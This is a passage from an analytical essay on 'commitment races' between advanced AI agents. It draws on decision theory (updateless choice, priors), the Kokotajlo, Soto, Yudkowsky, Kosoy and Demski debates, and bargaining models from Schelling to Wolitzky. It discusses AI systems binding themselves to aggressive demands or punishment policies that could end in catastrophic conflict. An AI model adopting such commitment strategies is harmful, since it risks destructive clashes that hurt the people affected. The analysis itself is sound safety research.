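The same structure can arise in Chicken. Suppose two developers each made half of the predictors on the road. Alice knows that 8 per cent of all predictors are crazy, but has no idea how the crazy ones are divided between the developers. If she binds herself now, she expects to lose 0.8, which is better than the 1 she would lose by yielding. If she first finds out who made the predictor she faces, her probability that it is crazy will range from 0 to 16 per cent. Binding herself could then mean an expected loss of 1.6, so she will yield if she judges options by their worst case. An Alice who reasons this way and can see it coming will bind herself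 before she finds out. An Alice with precise probabilities would wait, because she might learn that this developer's predictors were safer or more dangerous than average and could choose accordingly.

Here the cautious rule makes Alice hurry to commit before she learns more, which is the behaviour Kokotajlo warned about. She rushes because her opinion is precise now and she expects it to become imprecise. In the original game, she held back because her opinion was imprecise from the start, with probabilities on both sides of the threshold.

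An updateless Alice would not need to rush even in this case. She could find out who made the predictor and still keep straight, the policy she valued at −0.8 before learning anything. Soto and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about much else in the discussion under Soto's essay, but they agree that an updateless agent need not avoid learning things, because its prior already determines how it will respond to whatever it learns. The motive to commit early in order to stay ignorant therefore applies to agents that are both updateful and cautious about imprecise beliefs.

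## Theoretical arguments that arbitrary priors produce clashing commitments

An arbitrary prior becomes dangerous when an agent that has committed itself meets another that committed just as decisively but started from different probabilities. Several writers argue that such agents will make incompatible commitments, and that greater intelligence won't reliably prevent this. Others reply that any agents intelligent enough to be dangerous will also be able to avoid such conflicts.

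### Two definitions of a fair share

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war, although both only wanted to protect themselves.

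Both solutions are rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. They start from the set of outcomes the two parties could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. John Nash's rule, from 1950, selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule, from 1975, is based on the most each party could gain without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. It selects the best outcome at which both parties get the same fraction of their own maximum.

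Suppose Karl and Nora are bargaining, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. If Karl gets *u*₁, the most Nora can get is *u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁². Nash's rule maximises the product of their payoffs, *u*₁(1 − *u*₁²). Its slope, 1 − 3*u*₁², is zero when *u*₁ = 1/√3, so Karl gets 0.577 and Nora gets 0.667. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most they could get. That maximum is 1 for both, so their payoffs are equal, and solving *u* = 1 − *u*² gives 0.618 each.

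Karl does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nora does better under Nash. The table shows what happens if each refuses to accept less than their own rule would give them.

| Karl's rule | Nora's rule | Karl demands | Nora demands | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | They agree |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | They agree |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.577 | 0.618 | They agree, with 0.049 to spare for Nora |
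| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | 0.618 | 0.667 | They cannot agree, and both get 0 |

Two agents with different rules therefore clash only if each has the rule that favours it. An agent that adopts a rule early can't know whether it will clash with the other agent, because which rule favours it depends on the game. Suppose Karl can't get more than 0.7. The Nash outcome stays the same, since it already gave him less than that. But Karl's maximum has fallen, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives him only 0.515 and Nora 0.735. If Karl insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nora on Nash, they demand 0.515 and 0.667, and both demands can be met.

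The capped game also shows why careful designers could disagree about the rules. Nash's rule follows from the principle that removing options nobody would have chosen should not change the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this with the principle that a party should not end up worse off when its opportunities improve. Both principles are reasonable, but no rule can satisfy both along with the other standard requirements.

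Parties that weigh the risk of breakdown need not clash just because they disagree about what is fair. Let *q* be Karl's probability that Nora will insist on 0.667. Demanding 0.618 has an expected value of 0.618 × (1 − *q*) for him, while demanding 0.577 gets him 0.577 for certain, so he should make the higher demand only if *q* is below 0.066. Nora's threshold, calculated the same way, is 0.073. They clash only if each is about 93 per cent sure that the other will settle for less, and few sensible priors would make them both that confident. Larger disagreements are more dangerous. An agent choosing between a demand for $9 and a certain $5 should demand the $9 if the risk of breakdown is below 44 per cent.

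Kokotajlo's two systems could not weigh the small amount in dispute against the cost of a war, because they had bound themselves to punish bullies in general long before they met. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, raises the same concern in a research agenda from April 2026. An AI system might make its commitments credible by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. This could help systems cooperate, but it could also let several of them lock in incompatible demands. The agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

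### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented a forerunner of updateless choice called timeless decision theory, thinks commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they face a committed opponent. In his example, two players receive $10 only if they agree how to divide it. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player can expect slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by demanding more than $5. Making the demand earlier or more firmly doesn't change this.

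The policy makes disagreements about fairness much less damaging. Suppose Karl demands 0.618 and Nora, who thinks his fair share is 0.577, accepts with a probability just below 0.577/0.618, or about 93 per cent. Their negotiations now fail 7 per cent of the time instead of always. Karl and Nora can each expect about 0.577, though Nora would have had 0.667 under her own rule. Only one of them needs to use the policy. Negotiations fail more often when the disagreement is larger. Against someone who sincerely believes they are entitled to $9 of the $10, they fail 44 per cent of the time.

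Soto objects that if Yudkowsky punishes anyone who demands more than he thinks fair, a rival could go one level up and punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from the rival's own. That would give Yudkowsky a reason to change his idea of fairness. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently smart agents will bargain in a way that doesn't reward anyone for trying to be one level more sophisticated than the other, and that anyone who tries will lose by it. Soto grants that a superintelligence could bargain like this but asks why most of them would. Preferring such a policy is itself an idea of fairness, which an agent that started with different beliefs might not share. Refusing an unfair offer also leaves the refuser worse off than accepting it would.

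DiGiovanni adds that when a game treats its players differently, several divisions can each look like the obvious fair one. Agents also have to choose their policies before they have common knowledge of each other, which is what makes commitment races difficult.

Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one particular game, and Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general theory of choice. Yudkowsky accepted that there is a basic structural problem he can't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have. His example still shows that agents can resist exploitation without fighting over every disagreement, but it gives little evidence about whether AI systems will bargain this way.

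### Choosing what to react to

Soto makes a more general argument that includes fairness as one case. There is no rule, independent of an agent's beliefs, for when it should let information affect its actions. Agents with different priors will therefore decide this differently, and their policies may be incompatible.

Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use only moves the problem. A rival can still influence that decision if it depends on everything the agent has learned, and otherwise the agent has decided in advance what to ignore. There are many policies between reacting to everything and reacting to nothing, and they can't all be ranked from most to least reactive. For example, one agent might react to new mathematics but not to a rival's threats, while another might do the opposite.

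Beliefs about how the other agent thinks can have the same effect. Suppose Ann is confident that Ben will simulate her and adapt to whatever he finds, so she commits to keeping straight. Ben thinks that if he simulates Ann, she will notice and become more aggressive, so he relies on his prior instead. If that prior gives a high probability to Ann swerving, he also keeps straight, and they crash even though each had a coherent reason for their choice.

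Soto admits that the priors needed for this seem strange and are therefore probably uncommon. But an AI system could notice the race early in its development, while its beliefs are still strange and poorly supported, and commit itself before correcting them.

Yudkowsky replies that learning something could leave a rational agent worse off only if another agent punished it for learning, which would also hurt the punisher. Soto, however, is concerned with how agents act on information rather than with learning itself. Updateless agents still have to choose in advance whether to act on what they learn, and their priors determine that choice. An agent whose prior leads it to expect that rivals will exploit any flexibility will ignore information that another agent would use.

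Soto also questions the assumption that superintelligent agents will find coordination easy because they find so much else easy. A sufficiently capable system will beat a human at Go because the difficulty of that task is fixed, but beating a copy of itself gets harder as the system improves. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because more intelligent agents get better both at finding reliable ways to cooperate and at finding ways to get a larger share. Their ability to cooperate may grow faster, but that assumption needs its own defence.

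### Agents that give way at different speeds

Vanessa Kosoy, the commenter who told Dai that the choice of prior is subjective, works on mathematical theories of learning agents. In the same discussion, under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy describes in more detail how priors could affect bargaining. Each agent starts with its most optimistic hypotheses, under which it can get its best possible payoff. When these fail, it moves on to less optimistic ones, so its demands gradually fall. Eventually some group of agents can guarantee all its members what they demand. That group fixes its strategy, and the remaining agents continue to bargain.

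An agent's prior affects how quickly its demands fall because it determines how many hypotheses the agent has to rule out at each level. In a simplified example, Ann and Ben repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both start by demanding an average payoff of 5 and lower their demands at a steady rate, but Ben may do so faster than Ann.

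| Ben's speed compared with Ann's | Ann's average payoff | Ben's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 3 | 3 |
| Twice as fast | 3.57 | 2.14 |
| Five times as fast | 4.23 | 1.15 |
| More than six times as fast | 1 | 1 |

If Ann and Ben give way at the same speed, their demands become compatible when both have fallen to 3, and they cooperate every time. If Ben gives way faster, Ann gets a better deal, in which she sometimes defects while he cooperates. But Ben can always get 1 by defecting, without any agreement. If his demand falls to 1 while Ann still demands more than 4.33, the most she could get in a deal that gave him 1, he stops haggling and defects. Ann's best response is to defect too, so she loses everything she could have gained from an agreement because she gave way too slowly.

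This matches Kosoy's general claims about two agents. If they take about the same time to come down from their best payoff to the one they can guarantee alone, they reach an efficient outcome, meaning that neither could do better without the other doing worse. If the agents are very different, they may both defect. Kosoy doesn't find this surprising, because the original argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma assumed that the other player was like you.

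An agent that could choose how quickly to give way would want to do so slowly, but not too slowly. Kosoy notes that when all the agents can learn how quickly to give way, they face a version of Chicken, in which bargaining hard corresponds to driving straight and bargaining softly to swerving. Ann and Ben therefore can't escape the conflict by each choosing the prior that would serve them best, because the same conflict arises over how to bargain.

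Kosoy argues that no prior is best and that any theory of choice will have this problem. In a game of Chicken against a rock with the word "straight" written on it, any sensible agent will swerve. If an ideal theory led to a unique outcome in every game, two agents following it would have to treat each other symmetrically, for instance by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The rock would then do better against an ideal agent than a second ideal agent would. Dai replies that a rock doesn't have a decision theory, so the example doesn't explain why an agent that has one might reasonably decline to adopt a supposedly better one.

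Dai was also dissatisfied with the idea that the choice of prior is subjective, and has said elsewhere that priors may not be merely subjective. Dai sees what priors are and what they should contain as open problems in philosophy. Kosoy expects there to be a right class of equivalent priors but no single correct prior within it. Two priors are equivalent if neither ever gives a possibility more than some fixed multiple of the probability that the other gives it. Kosoy also expects engineers choosing a prior for an aligned AI to get similar results from different reasonable choices.

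That may be enough for an agent that learns over a long period, because evidence can eventually outweigh a constant factor, but it isn't enough for a single early commitment. In Chicken, with the threshold at 10 per cent, a driver who gives unresponsive rivals a probability of 5 per cent commits and a driver who gives them 20 per cent doesn't, even though the two probabilities differ by a factor of only four.

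Kosoy's account, from September 2023, was informal and described research that was then unpublished. Kosoy first wrote that such agents converge to efficient outcomes, then withdrew this as a general claim, saying that some of the reasoning had been confused and some statements wrong. The corrected version requires two agents to be similar. With three or more, several incompatible groups can form, and the outcome can be inefficient even if the agents are identical. Dai found the revised account plausible if the mathematics worked out. Kosoy's account is therefore better evidence that different priors could produce clashes than that they usually would.

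### Lizard worlds

The priors in these examples differ over realistic questions, such as how stubborn other drivers are. Demski points out that an updateless agent's behaviour can also depend on possibilities unrelated to its situation.

In Demski's example, an agent starts with a 50 per cent probability that it will find itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to behave that way everywhere, including on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where the predictor from counterfactual mugging asks it for $100. Paying would normally be the best policy by the agent's prior, with an expected value of $450. But if the lizards' reward is worth more than that, an updateless agent will refuse to pay, because it still weighs its policies by its initial probabilities even though it can see that it's on Earth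 and that there are no lizards.

Even a very unlikely world can change what an updateless agent does if the reward there is large enough. Suppose Alice is playing Chicken and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other driver won't respond to her. Binding herself to keep straight has an expected value of −2 and yielding has an expected value of −1, so she should yield. But suppose her prior also includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a world whose inhabitants give 2,000 to anyone with a policy of never swerving. This adds 2 to the value of binding herself, raising it to about 0. If Alice is updateless, she will then keep straight on an ordinary road, even though she knows these inhabitants don't exist. The other driver is unlikely to predict this, and a second agent whose prior includes slightly different inhabitants might yield instead.

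One remedy is a narrow prior that leaves out such worlds, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn, since it can't discover that it lives in a world to which it gave no probability. Demski concludes that updateless agents need some way to stop giving weight to possibilities they have ruled out, even though this gives up some of the benefits of updatelessness.

Dai doubts that the problem is special to updateless agents. An ordinary agent might believe that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and it too would act strangely all its life. Dai suggests that a reasonable prior would give such beliefs very little weight in both cases. Demski replies that the problem is significantly worse for updateless agents, because they always care about the reward the lizards would have given, whereas an ordinary agent stops caring once it is sure it's on Earth.

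Another commenter points out that for every world that rewards a policy, there may be one that punishes it, so their effects could cancel. Demski accepts that the original claim was too strong but does not expect all the effects to cancel. Demski still thinks that in many situations, an updateless agent with a broad prior would be influenced more by imaginary alternatives than by what it knows about its surroundings.

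The argument applies more directly to an agent like AIXI than to a trained network, which has no explicit list of worlds to weigh. But if engineers built an updateless agent on top of such a network, they would have to supply a prior and check it for possibilities like these.

### Commitments that rivals cannot foresee

In the arguments so far, the agents' commitments clash because their priors differ. A hidden prior can cause a clash even if it is sensible, because a commitment that rivals don't know about doesn't deter them, as with the secret doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, and the agent gives up its flexibility for nothing.

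Suppose Alice has bound herself to keep straight, and a driver who would swerve if he knew this has a probability *v* of finding out. If he doesn't find out, he assumes that she will swerve and keeps straight. Her expected loss is then 10 × (1 − *v*), compared with a loss of 1 if she yields, so binding herself is worthwhile only if *v* is above 90 per cent. If 5 per cent of drivers would keep straight even if they knew, *v* has to be above about 95 per cent. Committing can therefore be worse than yielding even when rivals usually detect the commitment.

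An agent would have no reason to make a commitment it knew others couldn't see. The danger is greatest for agents that overestimate how well others understand them, and for updateless agents, which are committed by the way they make choices. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo treats bluffing as impossible between agents that make deals by predicting each other, because each has many others observing its thoughts. But if an agent's prior is hidden, those observers can't tell which policy looked best from it. They might correctly guess that the agent is updateless and still be wrong about what it will do.

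A rival can also choose not to see the other's commitment. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay imagines a driver who puts on a blindfold, so that the other driver has no reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replies that this doesn't end the race, because a driver who puts on a blindfold has committed to acting on their prior, in the hope that the other will notice and adapt. If both drivers do this and have priors that favour keeping straight, they crash.

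The argument is weaker for commitments that others can observe directly. A driver can throw out her steering wheel in full view without revealing the probabilities behind her decision. The same is true of the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of a subagent with auditable instructions. A hidden prior therefore makes a commitment useless mainly when others can discover it only by working out how the agent reasons.

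### Whether advanced agents will converge

If different priors cause these clashes, agents might avoid them by coming to share a prior and knowing that they share it. Sharing it isn't enough, because two drivers who both put the chance of an unresponsive rival at 5 per cent will both commit and crash. If a driver knew that the other had the same prior and reasoned the same way, they would realise that the other was about to commit too, and that 5 per cent was far too low.

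One proposal is that all agents follow the same rule, updating on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so none would rush to commit before thinking about its rivals. They could still pay the predictor in ordinary counterfactual mugging, because the result of a coin toss is an observation. They would refuse if the predictor used a distant digit of π instead of a coin, since they could calculate the digit. The commenter who suggests the rule accepts this loss and thinks such cases are rare.

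Soto has two objections. First, philosophers have long disputed whether there is a sharp line between what we learn by reasoning and what we learn from experience. This may not matter much in practice if advanced agents happen to draw the line in the same place. More seriously, an agent that ignores the rule can exploit one that follows it, because the follower may work out by reasoning alone that its rival is certain to keep straight, and will then swerve. Following the rule is safe if everyone else does, but Soto doubts that they all will, especially if some committed themselves before their beliefs had time to converge.

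Another proposal is to reason from behind a veil of ignorance, as if you did not yet know who you were or what you wanted. A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* imagines an agent that has just woken up, with its goals written in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, the agent could commit to cooperating with every other agent in the same position, and it would expect to gain from this because it doesn't yet know which goals it has.

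But there may be more than one natural veil. Soto supposes there are five, each of which would prevent conflict if everyone adopted it. Some agents would do slightly better under the third and others under the fifth, so an agent that prefers the third might commit early to accepting no other. Agents would then be racing to commit to a veil. Even behind a single veil, agents might approve of aggressive commitments if a few powerful agents stood to gain enormously from them. Soto's example is an agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips it has.

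In 2025, DiGiovanni gave a reason to doubt that reflection would lead intelligent agents to converge on the same answers. Some philosophical questions, such as which prior to use, how to choose under uncertainty and when to trust an intuition, affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake but have no clearly verifiable answers. An AI system could excel at every task with objective feedback and still approach these questions in a way that people would reject on reflection.

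DiGiovanni illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between two copies of a highly capable system. One estimates a 0.213 probability that distant superintelligences make decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind this estimate. The first replies that they worked well in many different tests in the past. But an agent needs such principles to decide what counts as working well and whether success in those tests is a guide to such a different question, and the copies don't resolve this problem.

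DiGiovanni's conclusion is about whether AI systems will come to share the views people would endorse, but the same reasoning applies to whether they will come to agree with each other. Even agents that accept the same theory of choice may apply it differently, because none can apply it perfectly. DiGiovanni's example is someone who commits to accepting any offer above 20 per cent because she fears a fight. She would have preferred Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing if she had thought of it.

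Soto thinks it unlikely, meaning below 50 per cent, that most superintelligences will converge on the same high level of updatelessness, that they will all be able to reason from roughly the same veil of ignorance, and that they will coordinate easily from the start without falling into commitment races. This estimate is one researcher's judgement and is not based on a model or data.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic. He expects advanced AI systems to cooperate better than people do, and people already maintain societies that mostly function. He also points out that real agents don't start out as the pure consequentialists of his original argument. Evolution, culture or training will usually have given them some resistance to exploitation, and aggressive commitments are a bad choice against opponents who resist. Dai doubts that this will be enough. AI systems that learn from people how to bargain,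 or defer to them, may bargain no better than people do, and future threats may be unlike anything in human experience.

Agents may still agree when they lack objective feedback. Systems trained on much the same text by similar methods could acquire the same habits of fairness, even if no one has shown that those habits are correct. Researchers can test for this by pairing agents from separate training runs, without settling which prior is right.

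## What bargaining models say about unpredictable opponents

Economists have studied binding commitments in bargaining since the 1950s. Their models help show when uncertainty about a rival discourages an agent from committing, and how often two agents clash once both have chosen whether to commit. Two simple calculations introduce the main effects.

### How many stubborn rivals it takes to deter commitment

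Suppose a large population of agents meet in pairs to play Chicken. If only one of the two has committed, it gets 1 and the other yields and gets −1. Both get 0 if neither has committed, and both get −10 if they crash. Let *r* be the share of the population that has already committed. An agent that commits wins against the uncommitted and crashes into the rest, so committing is worth

(1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × (−10) = 1 − 11*r*.

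An agent that holds back gets 0 against uncommitted opponents and −1 against committed ones, so the expected value of holding back is −*r*. Committing is therefore better only while *r* is below 0.1.

The more rivals have committed, the less an agent gains by committing. If nobody has committed, the first agent to do so gains 1 at every meeting. If 20 per cent have committed, committing is worth −1.2 and holding back is worth −0.2. If successful strategies spread, the population will drift towards 10 per cent committed, where both choices are worth −0.1 and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. Everyone would do better if nobody committed, but each agent would then have a reason to commit.

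Uncertainty about *r* doesn't by itself deter an agent that maximizes expected payoff from committing. If the agent thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.18, it should commit, just as it would if *r* were known to be 0.09, because only the average affects its expected payoff. An unpredictable population therefore deters it only if the unpredictability raises its estimate of how many rivals have committed. An agent that followed worst-case choice would consider only the 0.18 and not commit.

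### Where different priors help and where they hurt

Suppose that training gives an agent, with probability *q*, a hawkish prior that leads it to commit, and otherwise a prior that leads it to hold back. Two agents that share a prior, perhaps because they are copies of one model, either both commit or both hold back, so they crash with probability *q*. If they acquire their priors independently, they crash with probability *q*². With *q* at 0.3, independent priors reduce crashes from 30 per cent of meetings to 9 per cent and raise each agent's expected payoff from −3 to −0.9. Different priors help because Chicken goes well when one agent drives on and the other swerves.

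The result is different when two agents divide a pie. Each demands a share, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If both follow a norm of demanding half, they always agree. If each independently demands between 40 and 60 per cent, with every value equally likely, their demands are incompatible half the time, so each gets a quarter of the pie on average, even if they split whatever is left over when they agree.

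A narrower range of demands makes clashes easier to prevent, but not less frequent. Demands spread evenly between 49 and 51 per cent are still incompatible half the time, but agents can rule out clashes by each asking for one percentage point less. Agents in the wide range would each have to ask for ten points less.

Different priors help when agents must act differently and hurt when they must agree. Kokotajlo's two AI systems needed to agree on what counts as bullying, but one used a Nash definition and the other a Kalai-Smorodinsky definition. A real dispute can involve both kinds of problem, because the parties may have to settle who gives way and what would count as giving way.

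### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

Most economic work on commitment builds on Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The essay is about bargains in which both sides prefer any of a range of outcomes to no agreement. Each side would concede if it had to, and each knows this about the other, so the situation alone doesn't determine which outcome they reach. A bargainer can determine it by making itself unable to accept anything worse.

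In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can approach the third party, threaten to sell for $16,000, and offer a small payment for releasing the buyer from the bet.

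Schelling then imagines a culture in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound. If everyone knows what the house is worth to both sides, the first to make an offer with these words wins. But suppose the two bargain by letter, and each promise binds when its author signs it. The buyer may sign a promise to pay no more than $16,000 when the seller has already mailed a promise to take no less than $19,000. Both are then bound, and there is no sale. This is a simple commitment race, and each side has to consider how likely it is that the other has already signed.

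A bargainer who cannot receive messages has an advantage if the other side knows it, because a message cannot deter someone who never receives it. Schelling adds that failing to understand the other side's ways of committing itself can also help. A seller who knows that the buyer cannot recognise a binding promise knows that only his own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

AI systems built by different developers could be in this position. A system has no reason to make commitments if it and the other system both know that the other cannot verify them.

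### Commitments that may not hold

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of these tactics in 1982. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) restates the model in a simpler form and reproduces its main result.

Two players each demand a share of a pie of size 1. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. With probability *q* the loss is more than the whole pie, so the player won't back down. Otherwise the player loses nothing by backing down. Each player then either stands firm or accepts what the other has offered. If both stand firm, they get nothing. If both accept, they also split whatever is left over.

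Dutta proves that for any *q* there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability *q*². In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium has some risk that the players fail to agree.

Suppose *q*, the chance that a player is stuck with their demand, is 0.2, and Ann and Ben both plan to demand half the pie. Ann considers demanding 0.65 instead. Ben will be free to back down 80 per cent of the time. When he is free, he does better to accept Ann's demand, because accepting gives him at least 0.41 on average if Ann also backs down when she can, while standing firm gives him 0.40. If Ann is stuck, she gets 0.65 whenever Ben is free, for an average of 0.52. If she is free, she accepts Ben's demand as well and can expect 0.56. Overall she averages about 0.55, which is more than half, so a plan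 to split the pie equally isn't stable. The advantage disappears when *q* reaches one half, because Ben is then stuck too often.

The risk of failure in this example arises because Ann and Ben can each gain from being stuck when the other isn't. It doesn't come from differences between their priors, since they agree about every probability.

In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found an even stronger tendency towards conflict. In Crawford's model, players who make incompatible demands decide whether to stand firm. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's, as Dutta explains, chance alone determines whether a commitment holds, and the probability doesn't depend on the size of the demand. Both players demand the entire pie.

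A simplified version shows how this happens. Ann and Ben can each try to commit to taking the whole pie, worth 1, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one attempt succeeds, that player gets everything. If neither does, they split the pie equally, and if both do, they get nothing. If Ann expects Ben to try, her expected payoff is (1 − *q*²)/2 if she also tries and (1 − *q*)/2 if she doesn't. Trying is better by *q*(1 − *q*)/2, so she should try unless making the attempt reduces her payoff by more than that. If she expects Ben not to try, she gains even more by trying. When *q* is 0.8 and both try, they end in conflict 64 per cent of the time, and each can expect 0.18 instead of the 0.5 they would get if neither tried.

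If commitments were certain to hold, Ann would gain nothing by attempting one against a rival who was sure to commit, so a small cost would deter her. Unreliable commitments can therefore be harder to deter than reliable ones. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes two conditions for the 2008 result: it is uncertain whether commitments will hold, and players can attempt them only before negotiations begin.

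The simplified result also depends on conflict being no worse for Ann than letting Ben take everything. Suppose instead that each player loses an extra amount *D* in a conflict. If *q* is 0.8 and *D* is more than an eighth of the pie, Ann no longer gains by trying to commit when Ben also tries. The game is then closer to Chicken, where each player wants to commit only if the other probably won't. For AI systems, the incentive to commit therefore depends heavily on whether a failed negotiation means a lost deal or a war.

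Dutta also shows that conflict can disappear when players learn more before deciding whether to concede. Politicians often learn how much backing down would hurt them only after they take a public position and voters react, and their opponents can see this too. In Dutta's model, the penalty for backing down can be anything from zero to more than the whole pie, and each player observes both players' penalties with a very small error. If both face the same penalty, no equilibrium ends in disagreement. If their penalties are independent, the same is true as long as high penalties are common enough.

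Asking for more leaves less for the other player, who then has less reason to concede. If their demands are incompatible and backing down costs both players the same, the one who asked for much more backs down, unless the cost is too high for either to do so. Each would therefore prefer to make the smaller demand. The small errors are essential, and Dutta gives an example in which disagreement returns without them. Here a little uncertainty about an opponent prevents conflict, but only if both players understand what kind of uncertainty it is.

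Other models differ on how the pie will be divided. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, outcomes approach a generalised form of the Nash solution as the players' power to commit shrinks towards zero. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, players incur a penalty for conceding, and as the penalty becomes very high, the predicted outcome approaches a rule due to Kalai that fixes the ratio between the two parties' gains. So even agents that had studied this literature could disagree about what to demand, because the predicted division depends on how firmly they can bind themselves.

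With more than two parties, the voting rule also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists when agreement must be unanimous, while every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule. One likely reason is that a majority can leave out a member who has committed to an excessive demand, unless every member has a veto.

### Pretending to be obstinate

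In these models, players can try to bind themselves. A player who can't may still benefit if others suspect them of simply being stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) shows how such suspicions can determine who gets the larger share.

Each player in their model has a small probability of being an obstinate type, who always demands the same share and rejects only offers below it. Otherwise the player is rational and can imitate an obstinate type. Once two players have made incompatible demands, each waits for the other to give in, and both lose by waiting because they would rather have their share sooner. Economists call this a war of attrition.

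Let *a* be Ann's demand and *b* be Ben's, and let *s* be the rate at which Ben discounts the future. Ben will keep waiting only if Ann is likely enough to give in soon. Waiting costs him *s*(1 − *a*) per unit of time, because he delays the share he could have by accepting. If Ann gives in, he gains *b* − (1 − *a*). These balance when Ann gives in at the rate

*s*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Ben gives in at the rate that makes Ann willing to wait, which the same formula gives with their roles exchanged.

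Suppose Ann and Ben both demand 60 per cent and discount the future at 5 per cent a week. Each then gives in at a rate of 10 per cent a week. The longer Ann holds out, the more likely Ben thinks it is that she is obstinate. If he started out thinking there was a 10 per cent chance of this, he becomes certain after 23 weeks. If Ann started out thinking there was a 1 per cent chance that Ben was obstinate, she would need 46 weeks to become certain.

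But a rational player gives in as soon as they are certain that the other never will, so the two have to reach certainty at the same time. Ben has the weaker reputation, so he makes up the difference by giving in at the start with a probability of 90 per cent. If he doesn't give in then, Ann's suspicion that he never will jumps to 10 per cent, and they continue with equal reputations.

The table shows what rational players can expect when Ben's suspicion that Ann is obstinate stays at 10 per cent.

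| Ann's suspicion that Ben is obstinate | Chance that Ben gives in at once | Ann's expected share | Ben's expected share | Lost to delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Players agree quickly when their reputations are unequal, but only after a long and wasteful wait when they are equal. Abreu and Gul show that when the players can choose among many different demands, delay disappears as the probability that a player is obstinate approaches zero. The shares then depend on patience, so a player who discounts the future half as fast as the other gets two thirds of the pie.

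Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory by introducing obstinate types. Their subjects imitated these types, broadly as the theory predicts.

Abreu and Gul assume that both players know all the probabilities, know that the other knows them, and so on. This is a strong assumption about reputations, because people often misjudge how stubborn they seem. Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is obstinate, but each believes the other sees a 10 per cent chance that they are obstinate themselves. Both then think they have the stronger reputation. Each expects the other to give in immediately with a probability of 90 per cent, and expects to receive 0.58 of the pie on average, so their expected shares add up to more than the whole pie.

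Neither side gives in. Each takes the other's refusal as evidence of obstinacy, raises its probability that the other is obstinate from 1 to 10 per cent, and enters a war of attrition that could last 23 weeks. The expected loss is now 0.20, ten times what it would have been if one side had known that it had the weaker reputation. This loss could occur even if both sides had definite and reasonable priors about each other, because it comes from what each assumed about the other's prior.

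### What a bargainer can secure without knowing the rival's beliefs

Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asks what a player can guarantee with almost no knowledge of what the other player believes. Ann announces a plan of demands over time, and with probability *ε* she becomes bound to it. She knows only that Ben is rational, in the sense that he does what is best given some belief about her, and that he gives her announced plan a probability of at least *ε*. She doesn't know what else he believes. Wolitzky proves that the largest share she can guarantee herself is

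1 / (1 − log *ε*),

where log is the natural logarithm. This comes to about 30 per cent of the pie if her chance of becoming bound is 1 in 10, 13 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000, and 7 per cent if it is 1 in a million. Even a commitment that almost certainly won't hold is worth something.

To find this guarantee, Wolitzky works out the belief that would make Ben hold out longest. Ben would have to think that Ann is bound with the smallest possible probability, *ε*, and that otherwise she will give in completely, at a rate just high enough to make waiting worthwhile. He would accept her demand if he expected her to give in more slowly, and he would conclude sooner that she was bound if he expected her to give in faster and she didn't.

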